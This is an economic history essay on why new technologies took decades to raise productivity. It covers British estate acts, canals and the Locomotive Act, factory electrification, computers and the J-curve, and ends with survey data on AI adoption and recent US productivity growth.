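On many large estates, families used a legal device called a strict settlement to stop an heir from selling or mortgaging land, or granting long leases on it, without the consent of the next heir, who was sometimes a child or not yet born. *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, a Works in Progress essay by Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood, describes an owner who inherited in 1762 without the right to cut timber. Sixty-seven years later, the old trees were rotting where they stood.

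A family could ask Parliament for an estate act to change the terms on which it held its land, and Parliament passed 3,233 of these between 1689 and 1830. In 1695 the Duke of Bedford's family got permission to raise money on land at Rotherhithe, and by 1700 it had a large dock there. Other estate acts helped pay for canals or allowed 99-year building leases in London.

Works in Progress makes a strong case that settlements blocked some profitable projects. The acts' effect on national output is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many owners would have found another way without one or how many never applied. The acts clustered around London and the industrialising north-west, which suggests that owners sought them where growth had already made land more valuable.

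### Turnpikes and canals

Before turnpikes, local authorities had to maintain the roads but could not charge users, so they had little reason to improve them. A turnpike act allowed a group of local landowners and merchants to take over a road, borrow money to repair it and collect tolls. Britain had about 20,000 miles of turnpikes by 1840. Other acts allowed trusts to deepen rivers and companies to dig canals, and gave them the power to buy land from owners who refused to sell.

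According to Works in Progress, carrying a ton of goods one mile by road cost about 1.2 shillings in 1700 and 0.7 shillings in 1800, adjusted for inflation. On a navigable river, it cost 0.12 shillings in 1700. Suppose a ton of coal cost 5 shillings at the mine and a mill was 10 miles away. The mill would have paid 17 shillings for a ton delivered by road in 1700 and 12 shillings in 1800. Delivery by river would have brought the total to just over 6 shillings in 1700.

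A mill with a Watt engine burned about 20 tons of coal per horsepower each year. Moving that coal by a canal with those river rates, instead of by the road of 1800, would save nearly £6 per horsepower a year, a large saving when a Manchester mill spent about £20 a year to run one horsepower. The Duke of Bridgewater's canal halved the price of coal in Manchester. Part of steam's lag therefore came from the time it took to get coal to places without mines.

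The acts' share of the fall in costs is less certain. Works in Progress puts the total fall in transport costs at 75 percent, but the road figures show a fall of only about 42 percent, so much of the rest must come from goods that moved from roads to water. Better wagons, stronger horses and the new road surfaces of John McAdam and Thomas Telford also lowered costs. Merchants asked for turnpikes where traffic was already growing, and some of those roads would have improved anyway. The acts' effect is clearer for canals, because a company could hardly have dug one through hundreds of separate properties without the power to force owners to sell.

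### The man with the red flag

Turnpikes helped horse-drawn traffic but hindered steam carriages. In the early 1830s Goldsworthy Gurney and Walter Hancock ran steam coaches that carried paying passengers. A House of Commons committee reported in 1831 that the Liverpool to Prescot turnpike trust would charge Gurney's carriage £2 8s, compared with 4s for a loaded stagecoach. The trusts feared that heavy engines would break up their roads, and they earned their money from horse-drawn traffic.

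Parliament later added national restrictions. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on roads to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards in front with a red flag. An amendment in 1878 dropped the flag as a national requirement and shortened the distance to 20 yards. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles from these rules until 1896, when it allowed them up to 14 miles an hour, which officials reduced to 12.

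The speed limit mattered most for passenger travel, because a stagecoach could do 8 miles an hour or more. It mattered less for heavy haulage, because a loaded wagon went no faster than 4 miles an hour. British manufacturers sold many steam traction engines to farmers and contractors while the Act was in force.

The Act can have delayed ordinary motoring in Britain by only about five years, or ten at most. Between 1865 and 1885 there was no good alternative to the heavy steam vehicle, and steam carriages did not become common in France or the United States either. Carl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, and French firms began to sell cars regularly in about 1891. The lasting damage was smaller still, because by 1914 Britain had more motor vehicles than France. French firms still built more vehicles than British firms, perhaps partly because of their early start at home.

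The strongest objection to this short estimate is that the Act may have discouraged engineers from trying to build a light road vehicle at all. Nobody can count the designs they never attempted, but engineers in countries without such a law took just as long to build one.

### Who could build the machines?

Even where the law allowed a new machine, too few people might know how to build it. In the early 1780s only four British ironworks could cast the cylinder of a steam engine. Bessen and Nuvolari found that a shortage of practical skills also slowed high-pressure engines in Cornwall, power looms in the United States and the Bessemer process, a fast method of making steel. In the early years of American Bessemer steel, only three or four people in the country could build and run a plant.

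Britain trained craftsmen mainly by apprenticeship. A boy's family usually paid a master to teach him a trade for about seven years. A law of 1563 made this training compulsory, but judges applied it only to trades that existed in England when it passed. Adam Smith pointed out the absurd result that a coachmaker could not lawfully make his own wheels, because wheelmaking was an old trade, but a wheelwright could make coaches. Many of the new industries of Manchester and Birmingham escaped the law because they had not existed in 1563. Parliament abolished the requirement in 1814.

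*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, 2023) compares the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in counties that started with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill. Once wages and skill were taken into account, literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. Lancashire, for instance, had many makers of watches and precision tools before it had many cotton mills.

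These results seem to conflict with two earlier arguments, which compared places at different scales. Allen argued that high wages made machines worth buying, but he compared Britain with France. Wages could have been high in Britain as a whole while industry grew in the counties where they were lower. Heblich and Trew found that banks promoted industry, but they compared neighbouring parishes. A bank could have attracted mills from a few miles away without changing the total amount of industry in the county.

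Counties are few and differ in many ways, so the link between skills and growth may partly reflect some other advantage of the north. The skills may also have come from earlier industry. But the idea that skills helped growth fits what happened in farming, where labour shortages led to more use of machines in places with more trained mechanics. If it is right, the lag depended partly on how fast masters could train new mechanics, which Parliament could not quickly change.

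### Was 1688 the cause?

Some economists trace this to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange replaced James II and Parliament gained lasting control over the Crown. In an influential 1989 article, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that rulers could no longer seize property or refuse to repay loans. Lenders trusted the government more, the interest rate it paid fell from as much as 14 percent in the 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s, and a capital market developed that private firms could use.

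Gregory Clark's records of returns on land and rent charges, which go back to 1540, show no shift to lower returns from 1688. If property had become safer that year, buyers should have accepted lower returns from then on. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about forty years after the 1688 revolution and rose and fell with wars. Private manufacturers gained little from cheap government borrowing anyway, since the usury laws and the Bubble Act still limited how they could raise money.

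Works in Progress suggests that 1688 also mattered because Parliament then met every year and sat long enough to deal with private requests. Parliament passed about 25 acts per session between 1660 and 1689, 50 to 75 in the next few decades, and eventually 200 in some sessions. The economic historian Dan Bogart found that investment in roads and rivers rose substantially in the mid-1690s, which fits this account.

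North and Weingast argue that the 1688 revolution helped because it made property rights more secure. Works in Progress argues almost the opposite, that rights had been too rigid and the revolution helped because it let Parliament rearrange them, sometimes against an owner's wishes. Neither argument fits the timing very closely. Most enclosure acts came after 1750, and canal building began in earnest in the 1760s, more than seventy years after the revolution.

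### Which delays were real?

The evidence for a real lag is strongest for enclosure, because whether a parish was enclosed depended partly on the luck of which parliamentary committee it got. If wheat yields elsewhere were rising 0.3 percent a year, which is a guess, a parish with yields 10 percent lower was about thirty years behind. Transport comes next. Costs fell a lot, which clearly affected the price of coal, but nobody has separated the effect of the acts from everything else that made carriage cheaper. The Locomotive Act certainly kept fast cars off British roads, but only for a few years. Watt's patent comes last, because historians still disagree about whether it delayed or hastened better engines, and even twice as much steam power in 1830 would have raised national growth only slightly.

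This evidence cannot test "institutions" as a single cause. The word covers patents, family settlements, road tolls and apprenticeship, and Parliament's own record was mixed. It enclosed fields, but it also kept the cap on interest rates and required a man with a flag to walk ahead of steam engines on roads. If British growth is credited to good institutions and British delays are blamed on bad ones, no fact about Britain alone could disprove the explanation. Comparing Britain with France helps little, since so much else differed between them. Laws also followed the economy, as the clusters of estate acts near London and Manchester show. Historians can test a particular rule when it affected some people or places more than others, as the usury cut of 1714 did at Hoare's Bank, but the political settlement of 1688 happened only once and cannot be tested this way.

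## Were the lags shorter for electricity and computers?

Electricity raised productivity sooner than steam did. American manufacturing productivity jumped in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Steam's gains became visible in Britain about 60 years after Watt's patent and peaked 20 to 40 years after that. Computers raised American productivity growth from about 1995, 25 years after the first microprocessors and 44 years after the first commercial computers, so their lag was shorter than electricity's only if it is counted from the microprocessor.

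### Factories built around one shaft

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard comparison for computers in a short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. (A dynamo turns motion into electric current.) Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors made up well under half a percent of the power capacity of American factories at the end of that decade. The share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and passed half only around 1920. Homes adopted electricity just as slowly. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) repeats David's figure that 3 percent of them had electric light at the turn of the century.

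In a factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines and up through holes in the ceiling to the next storey. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the whole network turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and that when a shaft broke, a whole room stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

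The first factories to use large electric motors changed none of this. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement next to its old engines and connected the motors to the existing shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained access to cheap water power from a dam some distance away, but the work on the floor stayed the same. Most large plants had even less to gain. An engineer reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users, but that steam was still cheaper for large ones.

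From the mid-1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. In the last step, which engineers called unit drive, owners put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, considers the energy savings less important than this freedom to reorganise the factory.

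David's main explanation for the delay was that owners would have lost money by scrapping factories that still worked, much like the American millers who kept their water wheels. Architects and engineers also needed time to learn how to design the new plants, as the builders of cotton mills had a century earlier.

But electricity was also expensive for a long time. Its real price fell only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, then 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. By 1920 it was about a fifth of the 1902 price. Engineers did not have all the main parts of a general supply system until about 1902. The delay in the first 20 years was therefore largely technological, while old factories probably explain more of the delay in the next 20 years.

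### The jump of the 1920s

In the 1920s output per hour in American manufacturing rose 72 percent, or about 5.6 percent a year, after growing about 1 percent a year in the previous decade, according to the index that Devine reprints. In the same index, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, as manufacturers bought more and more equipment, and then rose by about half in ten years. By 1929 factories were producing 64 percent more than in 1919, with slightly fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital.

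David's 1990 argument included a piece of algebra that helps explain why the gains came so late. Let $s$ be the share of production that uses a new method and $c$ the saving on each unit. The total saving is $s$ times $c$, and in any year it grows by approximately:

$$\Delta(sc) \approx c\,\Delta s + s\,\Delta c$$

The first term is the gain from new users. If the technology spreads along the usual S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, this term is largest when about half of production has switched. The second term is the gain from improvements to the method, which reach more producers as $s$ rises. The sum therefore peaks after half of production has switched. American factories passed the halfway mark around 1920, just as productivity began to grow quickly.

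The timing alone doesn't prove that motors caused the jump. David and Gavin Wright compared industries and found that productivity accelerated more where unit drive had spread further. Crafts (2001) reports the result in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*. TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.5 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 percent in 1919–29, and unit drive accounted for 2.4 points of the later figure, or half of the acceleration. This estimate may be too high, because the industries that bought the most motors may also have been the best run. Large firms with professional managers were spreading at the same time. In about five years, Henry Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4, and only part of that reduction can have come from electricity.

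### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American TFP grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, according to an estimate David helped make. From 1966 to 1989, while firms were buying computers in large numbers, it grew 0.04 percent a year.

One answer is that computers were still a small part of the economy, as steam engines had been in 1830. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew about 17 percent a year and software 15 percent. Hardware earned 0.9 percent of national income and software 0.7 percent, so their combined contribution was:

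$$(0.009 \times 17) + (0.007 \times 15) \approx 0.26 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

This explains why computers added little, but David pointed out that it doesn't explain why TFP growth collapsed. He thought the country was at an early stage of a long reorganisation. By his measure, computers' share of the services that firms got from their equipment grew 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. The share of factory power from motors that drove machines on the floor had grown 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914. He warned against reading much into the match, which could be a coincidence.

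Many firms fitted computers into their existing systems, as factories had first done with electric motors. They used personal computers as terminals for an older mainframe, which took only a small fraction of the machines' capacity. With training, support and repairs included, a personal computer could cost a firm ten times its purchase price. Faster chips did little to reduce these additional costs.

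Productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 and 2.43 percent in 1996–2001, according to the estimates Crafts used in the 2004 article on steam. The contribution of computers, software and communications equipment to this growth rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole acceleration. More than a third of the extra contribution came from faster progress in making the equipment, and the rest from firms in general using more of it.

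The faster growth lasted until about 2004. On the official figures, American labour productivity grew about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3 percent a year over the next dozen years. Syverson (2022), in the presentation *The Productivity J-Curve*, found a slowdown in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, for instance, growth fell from 2.2 percent a year to 1.2 percent.

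### Steam, electricity and computers in the same units

In 2001 Crafts applied the same growth accounting to the three technologies. The table gives each one's contribution to growth in the country that led its development.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points of growth a year | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
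| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computers, software and communications, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| The same | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| The same | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Computers raised productivity much faster than steam did. Even at its peak in 1850–70, steam added only 0.41 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Crafts's later estimates, less than computers added in the years when Solow could not see them in the productivity statistics. The later estimates add up to a gain of about 25 percentage points in British output per worker from steam between 1830 and 1910, and about 27 in American output per hour from computers between 1974 and 2001. Computers therefore took 28 years to produce roughly the gain that steam produced in 80.

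Computers' lead over electricity is less secure. Statisticians estimate computer prices with hedonic indexes, which adjust for quality. If this year's machine costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, the index shows a large fall in price. Nobody has such an index for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated the effect of the adjustment by comparing American price figures with British ones, which still used the older method. It adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computers' contribution. Without it, the figure for 1974–90 would be about 0.5, close to electricity's 0.56.

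The electricity figures also have problems. Crafts had to use the size of the electrical industry in 1925 to represent the whole period from 1899, which overstates its early contribution. Spillovers, the gains from reorganised factories, account for 0.7 of the 0.98 points for the 1920s. Without them, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year. Crafts estimated the spillovers by multiplying the 2.4 points that David and Wright credited to unit drive by manufacturing's share of the economy, about 30 percent.

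Crafts included no spillovers for computers, because researchers had not yet found convincing evidence of any. If the estimates are right, most of electricity's contribution in the 1920s came from changes in how factories ran, while the measured gains from computers came mostly from making the machines and buying more of them. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

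### The productivity J-curve

A firm that installs a new computer system also has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and move its data. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and brings returns later. National accounts record the wages paid for it but mostly leave out the assets it creates, such as trained staff and better procedures, which are called intangible capital. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a theory on this omission, in which measured productivity dips while firms make these investments and climbs when they pay off, so a graph of it looks like the letter J.

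In simplified form, the correction to measured TFP growth is:

$$\Delta \ln A_{\text{true}} \approx \Delta \ln A_{\text{measured}} + \frac{\Delta I}{Y} - r\,\frac{\Delta U}{Y}$$

Here $I$ is the value of the unrecorded investment made each year, $U$ is the stock of intangible capital it has built up, $r$ is the yearly return on that stock and $Y$ is measured output. True growth is higher than measured growth when firms are increasing this investment, and lower when they are relying on intangible capital they built up earlier.

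Suppose a country produces £100 a year. For four years, its firms put £2 a year of their workers' time into new procedures. Each year's £2 returns 25 percent a year from the following year, with no wear and tear.

| Year | Work on new procedures | Extra output from earlier work | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 98.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
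| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 102.0 |

Measured productivity falls 2 percent in year 1 and jumps 2.5 percent in year 5, although true TFP never changes. In year 1 the workers still produce £100 of output, but £2 of it is procedures that nobody counts. In year 5, £2 of the rise comes from workers going back to their ordinary jobs, and the other 50 pence is a return on intangible capital. A forecaster who looked only at year 1 would think the technology had failed, and one who looked only at year 5 would overestimate its benefits.

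Nobody records $I$ or $U$, so *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) infers them from the stock market. If investors value a firm with an extra $1 million of computers at far more than $1 million above a similar firm without them, the excess is a rough measure of the intangible capital that goes with the computers. After correcting for the intangibles that go with hardware and software, the paper puts American TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official figure. The method depends on share prices being sensible. It is also hard to tell from this method whether computers brought the intangible capital or well-run firms simply bought more computers.

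Though large, the 15.9 percent gap explains little of the slowdown after 2004. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so it widened by about 0.3 points a year over the next 13 years, while American labour productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points. Measured growth was too low before 2004 as well, so correcting both periods closes even less of the difference. The widening gap is also a little awkward for the theory, because by 2017, more than 40 years after the microprocessor, the statistics should perhaps have been overstating growth as the old investments paid off. Firms may plausibly have kept starting new rounds of investment, first for the internet and then for smartphones and cloud computing, but that makes it hard to say when the J-curve should turn upwards.

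### Bad statistics or a weaker technology?

The J-curve concerns investment that statisticians miss. Mokyr puts more weight on the gains in consumption that they miss, such as better products, better medical care and the convenience of shopping online. He argues that GDP was designed for "a wheat-and-steel economy" and works much less well for one in which services make up 70 to 80 percent of output. He cites a half-serious calculation by the economist Brad DeLong that an iPhone built with the technology of 1957 would have cost 150 trillion dollars. He also thinks the problem is getting worse, because the statistics leave out more as new products appear faster.

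Only the last point could explain the slowdown, since a constant error would not change the growth rate, and it has not held up well. In 2016 the economists David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that errors in pricing computer equipment distorted the productivity figures at least as much in 1995–2004, when growth was fast, as after 2004, because the United States made more of the equipment itself in the earlier period. Syverson, in a 2017 article, found that the slowdown was no larger in countries where digital technology was a bigger part of the economy. Mokyr is surely right that GDP misses much of what people gain from digital products, but that probably doesn't explain why growth fell after 2004.

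In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon offers the simpler explanation that computers matter less than the inventions of the late nineteenth century. Electricity, the car, running water and modern chemicals changed almost everything people did, while computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information. He estimates that American TFP grew 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014. He adds that the old statistics also missed a great deal, such as the value of electric light and of no longer having to carry water.

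Mokyr objects that Gordon's pessimism contradicts itself, since people cannot fear that machines will replace workers and also complain that output per worker is hardly rising. This is a fair objection to anyone who holds both views about the same years, but it doesn't challenge Gordon's figures. A better reply is that many inventions together produced the 50 good years after 1920, so it is unfair to hold computers alone to that standard. In Crafts's table, which compares electricity and computers more directly, the two are about equal in their early decades. The main difference is that the computer boom ended sooner.

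If the J-curve explanation is right, weak productivity during heavy investment is a reason to expect a surge later. If Mokyr or Gordon is right, there is no reason to expect one, because the gains either have already arrived unrecorded (Mokyr) or were never large (Gordon).

### Why one company took almost a century to automate

National averages can hide what happens inside a firm, and the American telephone company AT&T is unusually well documented. In early exchanges, an operator connected each call by plugging a cord into a board. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, but AT&T began to install automatic exchanges only in 1919, when operators were a very large part of its staff. It converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

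*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T was slow to replace its telephone operators. The operators did far more than connect calls, and AT&T had built the rest of its business around them. To replace them, it needed telephones with dials, numbers that a machine could read, new directories, new ways of billing, and customers who knew how to dial. AT&T started automating only after it had adapted the company and the equipment to each other.

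Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in large markets. An exchange with 100 subscribers has to be able to make 4,950 connections, and one with 10,000 almost 50 million. Manual switching therefore became harder to organise as cities grew, while in small towns a machine replaced too few operators to justify its cost. AT&T automated more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940, mostly in the larger places, and reached the rest as equipment became cheaper and towns grew.

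Most of the 87-year delay between Strowger's patent and the last conversion was thus technological, in the narrow sense that the machine was not yet profitable. The delay in the first 28 years is better described as a problem of reorganisation. AT&T's position may have lengthened it, because few rivals could threaten a company that controlled most of the country's telephones, whereas in cotton spinning better mills replaced badly designed ones. When the change came, it was quick for the people it affected. In a second study, Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators who lost their jobs were more likely, ten years later, to be in worse-paid work or not working. Young women entering the labour market afterwards were about as likely to find jobs as before, mainly in offices and services.

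### Many technologies in many countries

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and historians chose them because they were important. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

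The estimate is based on curves of technology use over time. If one plots telephone lines relative to GDP, the curves for different countries have similar shapes, but some lie further to the right and some lie lower. A curve lies further to the right if the telephone arrived later, and lower if the country used fewer telephones for its income once it had them. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated these two effects for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They defined the adoption lag as how much older the best version in use in a country was than the best version in the world. The average lag was 42 years.

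A lag of that kind keeps a country's productivity lower because the country is working with old versions of the technology. In their model, new versions improve at a constant rate. If that rate were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a country 42 years behind would be using versions about a third less productive than the best.

Comin and Mestieri found that over 200 years the lags in poor countries shrank towards those in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively people used the technologies grew. On average, countries outside the West used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and the difference was larger for recent inventions than for old ones. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. With these adoption patterns as inputs, their model reproduces about three quarters of the widening.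 Late arrival accounts for a significant part of it in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounts for it in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why use remained low, but the reasons could include taxes, bad roads, scarce credit or obstruction by interest groups.

Newer technologies have arrived sooner, but probably not by as much as the estimates suggest. A sample that ends in about 2000 can include only the quick adopters of a technology invented in 1985, because no country could yet have taken 60 years to adopt it. Comin and his co-authors have estimated lags of more than a century for the earliest textile machines outside Europe and well under ten years for the internet, a difference too large to be explained only by when the data stop.

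Even in a rich country, new technologies spread slowly from place to place. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and four co-authors, 2025) identifies new technologies by phrases in patents, then tracks those phrases in online job advertisements. Of the technologies with the largest economic effect, 56 percent came from two areas, Silicon Valley and the north-eastern corridor of the United States. Jobs that use them take around 50 years to spread across the rest of the country, though this figure is an extrapolation because online job advertisements go back only to about 2007. Jobs for less skilled workers spread faster, while the most skilled jobs stayed near the place of invention for decades. It is striking that this process resembles the spread of steam and is about as slow, even in the age of the internet.

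### Have the lags shortened?

For first use, they have. Newer technologies reach a given country much sooner after their invention, and the difference between rich and poor countries has narrowed. For productivity the evidence comes down to three cases, and the dates look like this:

| Technology | Start of the count | Years to wide use | Years to a visible rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
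| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | about 60 | about 60 |
| Electricity, United States | first power stations, 1881 | about 40 | about 40 |
| Computers, United States | first commercial computer, 1951 | about 45 | about 45 |
| Computers, United States | first microprocessors, about 1970 | about 25 | about 25 |

"Wide use" means that steam supplied as much power as water, for electricity that motors made up half of the power in factories, and for computers that about half of American workers used one at work, which happened around 1997. The two rows for computers differ by 20 years, as much as steam and electricity do. David compared Edison's power stations with the first microprocessors, which gives computers the shorter lag. But the first commercial computers, from 1951, were for sale and in use, as Edison's stations were, so they are at least as good a match. On that basis, the lag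 between a technology's arrival on the market and its effect on productivity did not shorten between electricity and computers.

In each case the rise in productivity came at about the time that half of the relevant producers had switched, as David's algebra suggests it should. If that is a general rule, the timing of the gains from a new technology depends on how soon half of production relies on it, which can be decades after the first sale. A technology can also reach nearly everyone quickly and still be used little. The telephone spread everywhere, but many countries never used it as intensively as the richest did.

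## Is AI meeting the same frictions?

AI has spread through American business faster than steam or electricity did, but most firms use it lightly, and its effect on national productivity still looks small. The companies that build AI have had much less trouble raising money than British manufacturers did. The firms that use it, like early cotton mills, have to figure out how to reorganise their work around a new technology.

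### Trying AI and using it in production

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent had by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to "any business function", which also covers work such as marketing and personnel, and the share rose to about 17 percent. If the two answers are comparable, about two fifths of the firms that used AI in late 2025 did not use it to produce goods or services.

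On the broader measure, use rose from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Census figures reprinted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0 percent. By then the question referred to "Super Intelligence" because an executive order had made the Bureau change the name, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The change seems to have made little difference to the answers.

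Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. Use also varied by industry. In May 2026, about 40 percent of firms in the information industry and 14 percent in retail used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

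Most American firms are very small, so counting firms understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. Suppose nine shops employ five people each and one insurer employs 55. If only the insurer uses AI, the share is 10 percent of firms but 55 percent of workers. The real gap is smaller. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

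Household surveys give higher figures because many people use AI at work whether or not their employer has adopted it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In August 2026, 60.8 percent used it for some purpose and 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Overall use was up from 54.6 percent a year earlier, as Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. Use at work had barely changed since November 2025, when it was about 41 percent, according to TechInformed. Over the same period, the share of firms using AI rose by about a third, so some firms may have officially adopted AI that their staff were already using.

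Surveys of executives give the highest figures for AI adoption. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

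| What was counted | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | winter 2025–26 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | August 2026 | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Ramp's US business customers paying for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
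| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia using AI | early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US working hours spent using generative AI | August 2026 | 5.3% | Harvard University |

The share of working hours spent using AI matters most for productivity. If 40.5 percent of workers use AI for a combined 5.3 percent of all working hours, the average user spends about 13 percent of the week with it, or five hours out of 40. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.1 percent of all hours, about two hours a week for each user. In 1899, about 18 years after the first power stations, electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power in American factories. Hours and horsepower are different measures, but generative AI has reached a similar share less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

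Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent used it only to help workers with their tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations and tasks that involve AI, fewer than half of workers use it.

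Firms that have rebuilt part of their work around AI appear to be handing whole tasks to it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied how people use Claude, the model their company sells. Among businesses that had built Claude into their software, 77 percent of uses were automation, in which the model completes a task with little human involvement, compared with about half among people who used the chat website. These businesses were early adopters, and the data are from 2025.

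### Have the gains reached the productivity figures?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* puts average growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent in the 2010s and nearly 3 percent in the computer boom of 1995–2004.

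Productivity growth has clearly picked up, but the timing makes it hard to attribute all of the increase to AI. The acceleration began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when investment in AI was still tiny relative to the economy. Growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2022, although far more firms had started using AI.

Comparisons between industries offer some evidence that AI has helped. Syverson compared the rise in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth after 2019 with the industry's use of AI in 2025. Industries that used more AI generally improved more, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with large gains and little AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City,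 Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also found faster growth in industries that used more AI, but AI explained little of the national pickup, which came from a small group of industries. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimate that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about timing.

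All three comparisons share a weakness. The industries that use the most AI, such as information and finance, have also invested heavily in software for decades, and those older investments could be producing gains now.

The main rival explanation is that firms have been investing more and using their staff and equipment harder. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to these two causes. For example, a warehouse owner might have kept ten packers during the pandemic, when nine could have done the work, for fear of not being able to hire again. If one leaves and the owner doesn't replace him, output per hour rises 11 percent without any new technology.

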